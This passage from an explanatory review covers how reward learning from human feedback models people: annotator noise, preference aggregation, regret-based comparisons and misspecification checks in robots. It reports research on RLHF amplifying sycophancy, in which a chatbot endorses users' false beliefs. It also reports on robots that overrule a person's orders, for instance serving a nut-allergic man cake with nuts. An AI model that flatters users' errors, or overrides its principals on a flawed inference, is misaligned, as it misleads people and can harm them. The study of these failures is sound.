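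The researchers collected pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs. One annotator saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with a standard greeting three times, and scored the replies 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

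Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in PRISM where someone had scored the same answer inconsistently. They attributed 57% to the person having no preference and 32% to the person constructing one on the spot. For example, one annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight, since the researchers judged from the content whether a preference was plausible.

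If people with no preference toss a coin, the damage is limited. Suppose A is worth one point more than B, but a fifth of the choices are coin tosses. Annotators then choose A 68% of the time instead of 73%, and the reward model infers a gap of 0.78 instead of 1. If coin tosses are equally common in every comparison, they don't change which of two answers ranks higher.

But the inconsistency in PluriHarms was not neutral. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores that were 13.2 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. (The paper's abstract also describes the 13 points as the effect of filtering. Since it is the gap between the two halves, removing one half would shift the overall average by only about half as much.)

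The consistent annotators may not have been right. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 can't be very inconsistent, so part of the pattern may come from the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. The datasets also contain scores, and choosing between two concrete answers may be easier than scoring one. According to the paper, many such choices probably do reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better.

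### When people want different things

The Bradley–Terry model assigns each answer a single reward, as if all the comparisons came from one person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when annotators disagree, the reward model combines their preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by its average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival.

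Suppose people ask a chatbot how to cook lentils, and it has three possible answers. The lentil question is made up, but the values below come from an example in the paper. For the win rates, an answer counts as beating itself half the time.

| Answer | Value to the 60% with a pressure cooker and a hob | Value to the 30% with only a hob | Value to the 10% with neither | Average value | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
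|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure-cooker recipe | 10 | 0 | 0 | **6** | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| Hob recipe | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | **0.60** | **1.17** |
| "Buy a tin" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

Everyone in this example always chooses the answer that is worth more to them. The pressure-cooker recipe has the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But the reward model ranks the hob recipe first, because 90% of people prefer that recipe to the tin. It predicts that 54% of people prefer the hob recipe to the pressure-cooker recipe, although only 40% do.

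A short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explains why. At the best fit, the upward and downward forces on each answer's reward cancel. This means that

average predicted win rate of an answer = average actual win rate of the answer

The fitted reward model correctly predicts each answer's average win rate against a random rival, even when it gets individual pairs wrong. This predicted win rate rises with the answer's reward, so the answer with the higher actual win rate must have the higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

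Borda counts don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students, most of them from wealthy families, on college admissions. Most students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. This slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the grant. Giving more weight to strong preferences would solve this case, but the researchers warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

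The rule's ranking can also change for reasons unrelated to preferences. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many versions of the same answer. If the comparisons included three paraphrases of the hob recipe instead of one, the pressure-cooker recipe would come first, with a win rate of 0.58 against 0.56. Annotators can also exploit the rule. If everyone with a pressure cooker pretended to prefer the tin to the hob recipe, the hob recipe's win rate would fall to 0.40 and their favourite would win.

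Sometimes no set of rewards fits the comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example where two-thirds of choices favour A over B, two-thirds favour B over C, and two-thirds favour C over A. This happens if three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. To fit each comparison, the reward model would have to score the favoured answer ln 2, or about 0.69, points higher than the other. But the differences from A to B, B to C and C back to A must add up to zero. The best fit therefore scores all three answers equally and predicts 50% for each comparison.

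A more detailed reward model doesn't help with this, because distinguishing more answers exposes it to more of these cycles. In experiments on simulated data and three real datasets, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total error at an intermediate level of detail.

### What pooled comparisons can't reveal

A better algorithm can't recover the average values from the comparisons either. In a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, answer A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the other half, so B is better by one point on average. If B's values were 1 and −3 instead, B would be worse by one point. Half of the people choose B in both cases, so any algorithm must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one.

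The comparisons don't show which groups exist, either. Suppose half of the annotators rank three answers A-B-C and the other half rank them C-B-A. Every pair splits 50–50. The same would happen if all six rankings were equally common, or if nobody had a preference and everyone guessed. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more answers. In this example, such rankings would reveal the two groups, because B would always come second.

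*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that no estimator can use anonymous two-way choices to separate stable disagreement from forced answers by people who had no strict preference. Developers who want to know what disagreement means have to collect different data, such as the same annotator's answers to a question asked twice. Two firmly opposed groups would repeat their answers every time, while people who were guessing would match their earlier answer only half the time.

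Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a partial remedy, distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible values instead of one score. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data, such as who the annotator was, affects the comparisons.

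They tested the idea on an Anthropic dataset in which some comparisons were about which answer was more helpful and others about which was less harmful. They then checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
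| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of values, both, scored by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of values, both, scored by the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range of values for each answer made the reward model safer only when the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its range. This caution suits cases where people disagree about harm. In the Pell Grant example, though, it could lower the score of the answer that poor students need. The proof about average values still applies, so the method is better at flagging disagreement than at resolving it.

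### What people compare

The usual human model also assumes that people compare the total reward in each option. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people often compare the quality of the decisions instead. They studied short clips of behaviour, such as a few moves by a vehicle. If S is the total reward in a clip, the two models are

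Summed reward: P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂)))

Regret: P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret₂ − regret₁)))

In a task without chance events, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (S + V(end))

where V is the reward someone could collect from that position by acting optimally. Regret is therefore the amount that the behaviour in the clip threw away.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and a van starts five steps from its goal, so V is −5 at the start. In one clip the van drives two steps closer, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The regret of the first clip is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the regret of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much more likely than an even split.

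Knox and colleagues tested both models with people who had learned to play a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned money for reaching its destination and lost money for each step and for hitting a sheep. Removing participants who seemed not to understand the task left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choices people actually made. Regret described the choices better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

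The difference mattered more for the rewards the learner inferred. With between 18 and 91 comparisons, the learner that assumed regret produced near-optimal driving more often than the other. With 181 or more, both always produced near-optimal driving, though the learner that assumed regret usually scored slightly higher.

Preferences based on regret can also show things that preferences based on summed reward can't. Consider a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10 points. Someone who compares outcomes without error prefers winning to not playing, and not playing to losing, whether the prize is 9 points or 11. Someone who compares decisions prefers to play if the prize is 11 and not to play if it is 9, so their choices show whether the gamble is worth taking.

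If people compare regret but the learner assumes summed reward, the learner mistakes the quality of a decision for a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error. In the van example, the learner would give each step towards the goal 0 points and each step away −2. These values lead to the right route on the same map. Suppose a barrier then closes the road, and the only way round begins with a step back. If the learned reward depends only on the van's position and action, pushing against the barrier still earns 0 and stepping back still earns −2, so the van would push for ever, even though the true reward for every step is −1.

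For language models, the distinction often disappears. Knox and colleagues note that the two models agree when both options start from the same place, end the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also reports that either assumption leads to the main RLHF method. The distinction could return when an answer is one turn in a longer conversation. A clarifying question doesn't help the user immediately but may be the best response, and an annotator who values it for that reason is considering more than the reward in that turn.

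### How a taste for agreement reaches the model

A chatbot is sycophantic if it endorses a user's mistaken belief instead of correcting it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how a bias among annotators can cause this.

Take a prompt in which the user states something false, and consider every pair made up of an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Let P be the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing answer. The bias is

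B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

If the Bradley–Terry model can represent the annotators' preferences exactly, B equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. If annotators choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time for every pair, B is 0.49, so agreeing answers get about half a point more reward.

The last stage of training then amplifies the gap. For any τ, the change in the share of agreeing answers is

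covariance of agreement and exp(r / τ) / average of exp(r / τ)

with both quantities calculated under the old model. Suppose the old model agreed with the user 30% of the time and every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correcting one. At τ = 0.25 the new model agrees 76% of the time, and at τ = 0.1 it agrees 98% of the time. A modest bias among annotators has become the model's normal behaviour.

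A majority for agreement doesn't always have this effect, because a few outrageous errors that nearly everyone rejects can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if annotators prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it 99% of the time in the tenth, B is slightly negative. Strong optimization (a small τ) can reverse the direction again, because a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can dominate.

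Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models. For each question, they added a false suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's first answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy as the number of answers grew, while on the other prompts it reduced sycophancy.

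The experiment supports the claim that a biased reward leads to biased behaviour. It didn't measure annotators, so the claim that their bias leads to a biased reward rests on the proof and earlier work. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they haven't tested this.

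They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a fixed amount (half a point in the example) from the reward of each answer that agrees with the user. Applying it requires reliably detecting both that an answer agrees with the user and that the user is wrong. The comparisons can't be used to detect either, because they record a preference for agreeable falsehoods in the same way as a preference for good answers.

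### Trusting some comparisons less

Horter and colleagues' method, described earlier, addresses systematic bias more generally by lowering β for choices that a language model judges to be biased.

As with the man who stays up late, changing a single β can't reverse the inferred preference. If three out of four annotators choose the biased answer, that answer scores higher at any fixed positive β. But if β is 0.02 for the three biased choices and 0.98 for the sound one, the sound choice outweighs the other three, and the best fit puts the unbiased answer about 3.5 points ahead.

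The experiments support this. On CogBias, the large dataset behind the results reported earlier, Horter and colleagues also tried fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and random values. All did about as badly as β = 1. On BRU, a set of 205 questions about eight biases, the adjusted version was 49.2% accurate and the alternatives 9–10%. But the BRU test used only 21 questions, and the adjusted version's gain of 8.3 percentage points over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

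The results on CogBias depended on how many labels were biased.

| Biased labels for each unbiased one | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The researchers, not annotators, produced these labels by marking the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of cases. Real annotators would be biased on some questions and not others, and would also disagree, guess and misread. The system's knowledge of what counts as a bias came from an outside judge rather than from the training data. The judge was ChatGPT 5.2 for BRU and a much smaller model for CogBias. For CogBias, the knowledge also came from labelled examples that corrected the smaller judge's errors.

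The judge assesses the answer the annotator chose as well as whether the question is a trap, so that someone who avoids the trap still counts fully. This means the judge discounts people according to what they prefer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and reply that they intervene only where psychologists have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for errors in probability, such as judging that someone is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but a weaker one for preferences about tone or politics, where the judge would be supplying its own values.

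### Changing the human model

Several training methods replace the Bradley–Terry model. Raheja and Pochhi describe identity preference optimization (IPO), which addresses a weakness of DPO. If annotators always choose A over B, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when the gap is infinite. IPO instead minimizes the squared difference between 1 and the gap in favour of whichever answer the annotator chose. If annotators choose A with probability p, the best gap for that pair alone is 2p − 1, which never exceeds 1. When p is 73%, for example, the best gap is 0.46.

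IPO therefore drops the exponential formula but still pools different people's feedback. If every pair of the three lentil answers is compared equally often, IPO still ranks the hob recipe first, because the best squared-error fit also ranks answers by their average win rate.

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) borrows from prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Kwon and colleagues used for robots. Annotators label single answers good or bad instead of comparing two. The loss treats good and bad answers asymmetrically to reflect loss aversion. This makes the human model more realistic in one respect, but it assumes that an asymmetry found in studies of gambling also applies to judgments about text. KTO also treats each label as correct, so an annotator who marks a flattering answer as good still teaches the model to flatter.

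Nash learning from human feedback goes further and drops the single reward. It learns the probability that people prefer one answer to the other in any pair, and looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This works even when preferences are circular. In the example from Dong and colleagues, the solution is to give each of the three answers a third of the time. With the lentils, it is to give the pressure-cooker recipe every time, since 60% of people prefer it to either alternative.

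Nash learning makes no assumption about how rewards produce choices, but it does assume that winning comparisons makes an answer good. The majority's slight dislike of reading about the Pell Grant would still outweigh a poor student's need for it. If annotators prefer agreement to correction 62% of the time and there is no penalty for moving away from the old model, the winning policy is to agree with the user every time.

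## Can a system notice that its model of the person is wrong?

Every replacement for the Bradley–Terry model makes its own assumptions, so a designer who switches models still doesn't know whether the new one is right. It would be useful if the system could detect a bad model and stop or ask for help. Its ability to detect one depends on how the model's error affects the data.

### Errors that show and errors that don't

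Suppose a learner assumes that people choose cafés by distance and price, with weights it has to estimate. One café is near, another is cheap, and a third is neither. The learner scores the near café w, the cheap one 1 − w and the third 0, where w is between 0 and 1. A woman goes to the third café five days in a row because it is quiet.

At β = 5, her choice is most probable when w = 0.5, and even then its probability is only 4%. The probability of five such visits is about 1 in 10 million, compared with 1 in 243 if she picked cafés at random. Even the learner's best reward function therefore makes her behaviour 43,000 times less probable than random choice does, which is a clear sign that something is wrong.

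Now suppose there are only two cafés, one cheap and quiet, the other expensive and noisy. She picks the quiet one 90% of the time and doesn't care about price. A learner whose model includes only price will infer, at β = 1, that the lower price is worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 points to her. It then predicts exactly how often she picks each café, and more visits to the same two cafés only strengthen the inference. The mistake stays hidden until the cheaper option is no longer the quieter one, for example when a cheap, noisy café opens and the learner recommends it.

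The impossibility theorem describes the extreme case, in which every reward function fits everything a person does. Any test of fit can therefore catch only errors that make the person's behaviour improbable under every explanation available to the learner.

### Reading a low β as a warning

Ghosal and colleagues estimated β to measure how reliable a person is. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) used β to check whether a robot understands what the person wants. In that paper, people push a robot arm to correct it. If the person cares about something missing from the robot's list of features, the push will look like a poor way to achieve anything on the list. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations.

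The robot gives each path a cost, a weighted sum of the path's features, and applies the Boltzmann formula with lower costs counting as higher rewards. It estimates β together with the weights θ, keeping the overall size of θ fixed so that β has a definite scale.

1. List the candidate explanations. With three features, the researchers used 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, which makes 171 pairs.
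2. Generate 1,500 varied paths to stand in for everything the person could have done.
3. Start with equal probabilities and update all 171 by Bayes' rule after each demonstration.
4. Raise a flag if the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every set of weights.

After a flag, the robot can ask what the person meant or ignore the input. Even without a flag, the robot responds sensibly, because its beliefs about the weights hardly change when β is low. Horter and colleagues also lower β for input they distrust, but they rely on a language model's judgement, whereas here β comes from the person's behaviour.

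### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model included three features: the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop.

When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with high confidence. The most probable β was 100 for one good demonstration but only about 1 for all 12 together, because two people had passed too close to the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the robot's list, the robot found no convincing weights and put most of its probability on the lowest values of β.

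Two other tests went less well. In one, people again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position, from which some of the natural paths also avoided the laptop. The robot confidently concluded from those paths that the laptop was what mattered, the same mistake made by the learner that confused quiet with price.

In the other test, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot knew, but the robot's formula for it didn't match what people had in mind. The formula added up the distance over the whole path, so the ideal movement was to drop straight to the table and slide along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore scored poorly, although the robot identified the right feature from all 12.

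### Learning from a push

A robot that reacts to pushes can't weigh up every combination of weights and β in time. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from the push alone. The robot works out how the push changes the features it knows about, then calculates the smallest push that would have changed them in the same way:

β = k / (2λ × (size of the actual push² − size of the smallest push²))

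Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is the penalty on effort. Suppose k = 7, λ = 1, and the actual push has a squared size of 4. If the smallest adequate push has a squared size of 3.5, β is 7. If its squared size is 1, β is about 1.2, which suggests that most of the person's effort went into something the robot doesn't represent.

To learn what counts as a low β, the researchers recorded pushes from 12 more people whose aims they knew. β was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). The robot then scales each change to its weights by the probability that the push concerned a feature in its model.

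In a final study, another 12 people corrected either the height of the cup or its tilt. When the relevant feature was on the robot's list, estimating β made no significant difference. When it wasn't, a robot with a fixed β learned the wrong thing from the pushes. For example, it changed how high it carried the cup when someone was only trying to keep it upright. Estimating β significantly reduced regret in these cases (p = 0.001), and people reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046). The robot still didn't learn to keep the cup upright, because estimating β can't teach it a feature that isn't on its list.

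### Three explanations for one number

A low β has several possible causes. The woman who always goes to the third café gets an estimated β of 0 because the learner lacks a feature for quiet. A careless person who picks cafés at random gets the same estimate. So does someone who wrongly believes that the third café is the cheap one. In that case the learner has the right features, but its model of the person leaves out false beliefs.

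The right response depends on the cause. The system should add a missing feature to its list, give a careless person's choices little weight, and tell someone with a false belief the real prices. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a failure of the Boltzmann model. The pattern of choices can help reveal carelessness, since a person choosing at random among three cafés would visit the same one five times in a row only once in 81 tries. But β alone doesn't capture that pattern, and the pattern can't show whether someone likes quiet or has a false belief about prices.

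Systematic biases may not lower β at all, since the Boltzmann model perfectly fits the man who keeps staying up late.

Bobu and colleagues consider another problem more fundamental. The more reward functions a learner can represent, the more likely one of them is to fit the person's feedback by accident. They expect that only more, and more varied, data can expose the mistake. A robot with three features can easily get feedback that it can't fit, but the neural networks used as reward models for chatbots can fit far more patterns, including mistaken ones.

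### When obedience would be better

A robot that infers what people want might sometimes refuse an order, on the grounds that the person has made a mistake. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared such a robot with one that does exactly as it is told. In their model, a person gives an order at each step, and the robot uses all the orders so far to estimate the person's reward function. The measure is

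autonomy advantage = average reward from the robot's choice − average reward from obeying

If a robot has the correct model and prior and acts on its average estimate of the reward weights, its advantage over an obedient robot is provably never negative. The advantage is positive whenever the person sometimes gives bad orders. A less rational person makes the long-run advantage larger, but it takes longer to reach because the person's orders are noisier evidence.

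The guarantee disappears if the robot's model leaves out a feature the person cares about. Suppose a man with a nut allergy chooses between two cakes every day and always orders the one without nuts, which is cheaper on 60% of days. A robot that models only price infers that he likes cheap cake and treats the other 40% of his orders as mistakes. If it overrules those orders, it serves him nuts on 40% of days, whereas an obedient robot never would.

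Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten options, ten relevant features and noisy people (β = 0.5 in the notation used here). Robots that lacked features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the robots that always obeyed. The researchers conclude that a designer who is unsure should include too many features rather than too few.

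If the robot uses maximum likelihood, a wrong β doesn't change its choices, because only the scale of the estimated weights changes. A robot that also uses a prior can choose differently, because β determines how much weight the orders get relative to the prior.

### Would the robot have obeyed the first order?

The test Milli and colleagues propose for a missing feature relies on another property of maximum likelihood. Suppose the robot has seen only one order. If some set of weights makes the ordered option the best one, scaling up those weights pushes the order's probability towards 1. The most likely weights therefore make the order right, so the robot should agree with it.

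The robot therefore begins with a trial period in which it always obeys. It takes each order on its own, estimates the weights from that order alone, and checks whether it would have chosen the same option:

agreement = number of orders it would have chosen / number of orders in the trial

If agreement is close to 1, the robot starts acting on what it infers from all the orders. Otherwise it keeps obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one that skipped the trial when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

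Suppose the man now has ten cakes at ten prices, and the cake without nuts can be any of them. If the robot's model includes only price, the best cake must be the cheapest or the most expensive. The model can therefore explain only about 20% of his orders, and the robot remains obedient. With only two cakes, one is always the cheaper and the other the more expensive, so the model can explain each order on its own. The robot then passes the test and goes on to serve him cake with nuts.

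Adding features makes the test easier to pass, even if they are the wrong ones. With ten options and nine or more unrelated features, every option is the best one under some set of weights, so agreement is always 100%. Including plenty of features, as advised, makes the robot more obedient but also weakens the test for missing ones.

### Asking for another demonstration

A robot that suspects a gap in what it has learned can ask about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, deal with features that are on the robot's list but that people neglect when they demonstrate, perhaps because they can't keep track of everything at once. Their human model gives each feature its own rationality parameter:

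P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × amount of feature i)

If βᵢ is near 0, the demonstrations reveal almost nothing about θᵢ, so the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was busy keeping the cup upright.

The robot looks for neglected features by checking how much each one varies across demonstrations. Someone who passes the laptop at 29 to 31 centimetres every time is probably controlling the distance, while someone who passes at anything from 10 to 60 centimetres probably isn't. The robot compares this variation with simulations labelled by whether the demonstrator cared about the feature. A language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. When it learns from these, it assumes a high βᵢ for the named feature and a low one for the rest.

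Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Before giving new demonstrations, they either heard which feature the robot was unsure about, watched the robot attempt the task, or got no guidance. The score was the quality of the paths the robot would pick, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). It rose by 0.021 when people heard about the feature, but fell by 0.016 when they watched an attempt and by 0.018 when they got no guidance.

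That is a small gain, and most of it came from the change in β. When Merker and colleagues gave all the demonstrations equal weight, the score after an explanation also fell, by 0.017. When they assumed in all three conditions that people had focused on the neglected feature, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation helped mainly by justifying this assumption. The study always gave the robot the right feature to name, so it didn't test with real people whether the robot can find a neglected feature itself.

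Low variation can also mislead. If the laptop sits in a far corner in every demonstration, the distance to it may hardly vary even though nobody is paying attention to that distance, and the robot will have no reason to ask.

### Asking for a comparison

Asking people to repeat a demonstration makes them redo something they already found difficult. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows the person two paths and asks which is better. It keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards its estimates for neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of paths for which the person's answer should reduce its uncertainty the most.

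In simulations, this gave results 13.0% better than a standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one set-up. In a study with 12 people, the revised starting beliefs and an explanation of what to focus on each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and using them together worked better than using either alone. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. Again, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features.

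These questions rely on a Bradley–Terry model in which a person who is asked to focus on one feature ignores the others. Suppose path A keeps the cup further from people, worth 1 point, and path B keeps it further from the laptop, worth 2. If someone is asked to focus on the distance from people but still cares about the laptop, they will pick B 73% of the time at β = 1. The robot then treats that choice as evidence that they want the cup nearer to people. One participant reported that they liked balancing the features, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named one.

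Even when people follow the instruction perfectly, their answers show whether distance to people matters, but not how to weigh it against the laptop. In simulations with one neglected feature, the explained questions helped at first but then made the learned reward worse. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

Both methods recover the weights of neglected features, but they can't discover a feature that isn't on the list, and they don't check whether the Boltzmann formula is right.

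### Changing the person to fit the model

Telling people what to focus on changes how they answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* aims to cause such changes. If the learner's model of people is wrong, the designer can try to make people behave as the model assumes.

The experiments used the delivery game and the two preference models of Knox and colleagues, one in which people compare two clips by total reward and one in which they compare them by regret. The researchers told everyone what was worth points, then randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of two groups, each steered towards one of the models. They tried steering people by showing them each clip's total reward or regret, by training them to work it out themselves, and by rewording the question. The new question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for total reward and "Which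 path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

| Intervention | People per group | Answers fitted total reward better | Answers fitted regret better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training in a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

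Training was the strongest method a developer could use in practice, because showing people the numbers requires already knowing the reward function. Fatigue may explain why regret training did not carry over to a new game, since people in that group found it harder to focus and felt less able to work out the answer. The results also come from a select group. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment, mostly for not understanding the game or not paying attention.

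A better fit usually led to better learned rewards. In seven of the eight comparisons in the table, the steered answers produced near-optimal driving more often than the control group's answers. The exception was training people to compare totals in the same game. Their answers fitted the model much better, but the learned rewards were worse, which the researchers attribute to ambiguity in what can be learned from total-reward comparisons. Regret training in a different game improved the learned rewards without improving the fit.

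Attempts to steer people's answers can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each clip was likely to lead. Their answers moved significantly towards the regret model instead.

### Whose preferences are these?

The researchers stress that they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. Their experiments can't show whether changing how people express preferences also changes what they prefer, because participants were pursuing points the researchers had assigned rather than acting on their own values.

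Even so, there is some sign of a conflict. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained to compare totals rated their agreement with the rule they had learned at 4.2 on average, while people trained on regret averaged 6.3 for theirs. Many in the first group were evidently answering by a rule they didn't fully accept. This hardly matters in a delivery game, because the points define what is good. But when people judge which of two answers about abortion or grief is better, teaching them a rule for answering may determine part of what the developers wanted to find out.

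Training people to answer as the model predicts also makes it harder to notice that the model is wrong. When people answer in their own way, a poor fit can reveal the error. Once they have learned to answer as predicted, the fit will be good whether or not the model describes how they would otherwise judge. A developer who trains annotators could guard against this by also collecting some untrained answers and asking, as these researchers did, how often people disagreed with the rule.
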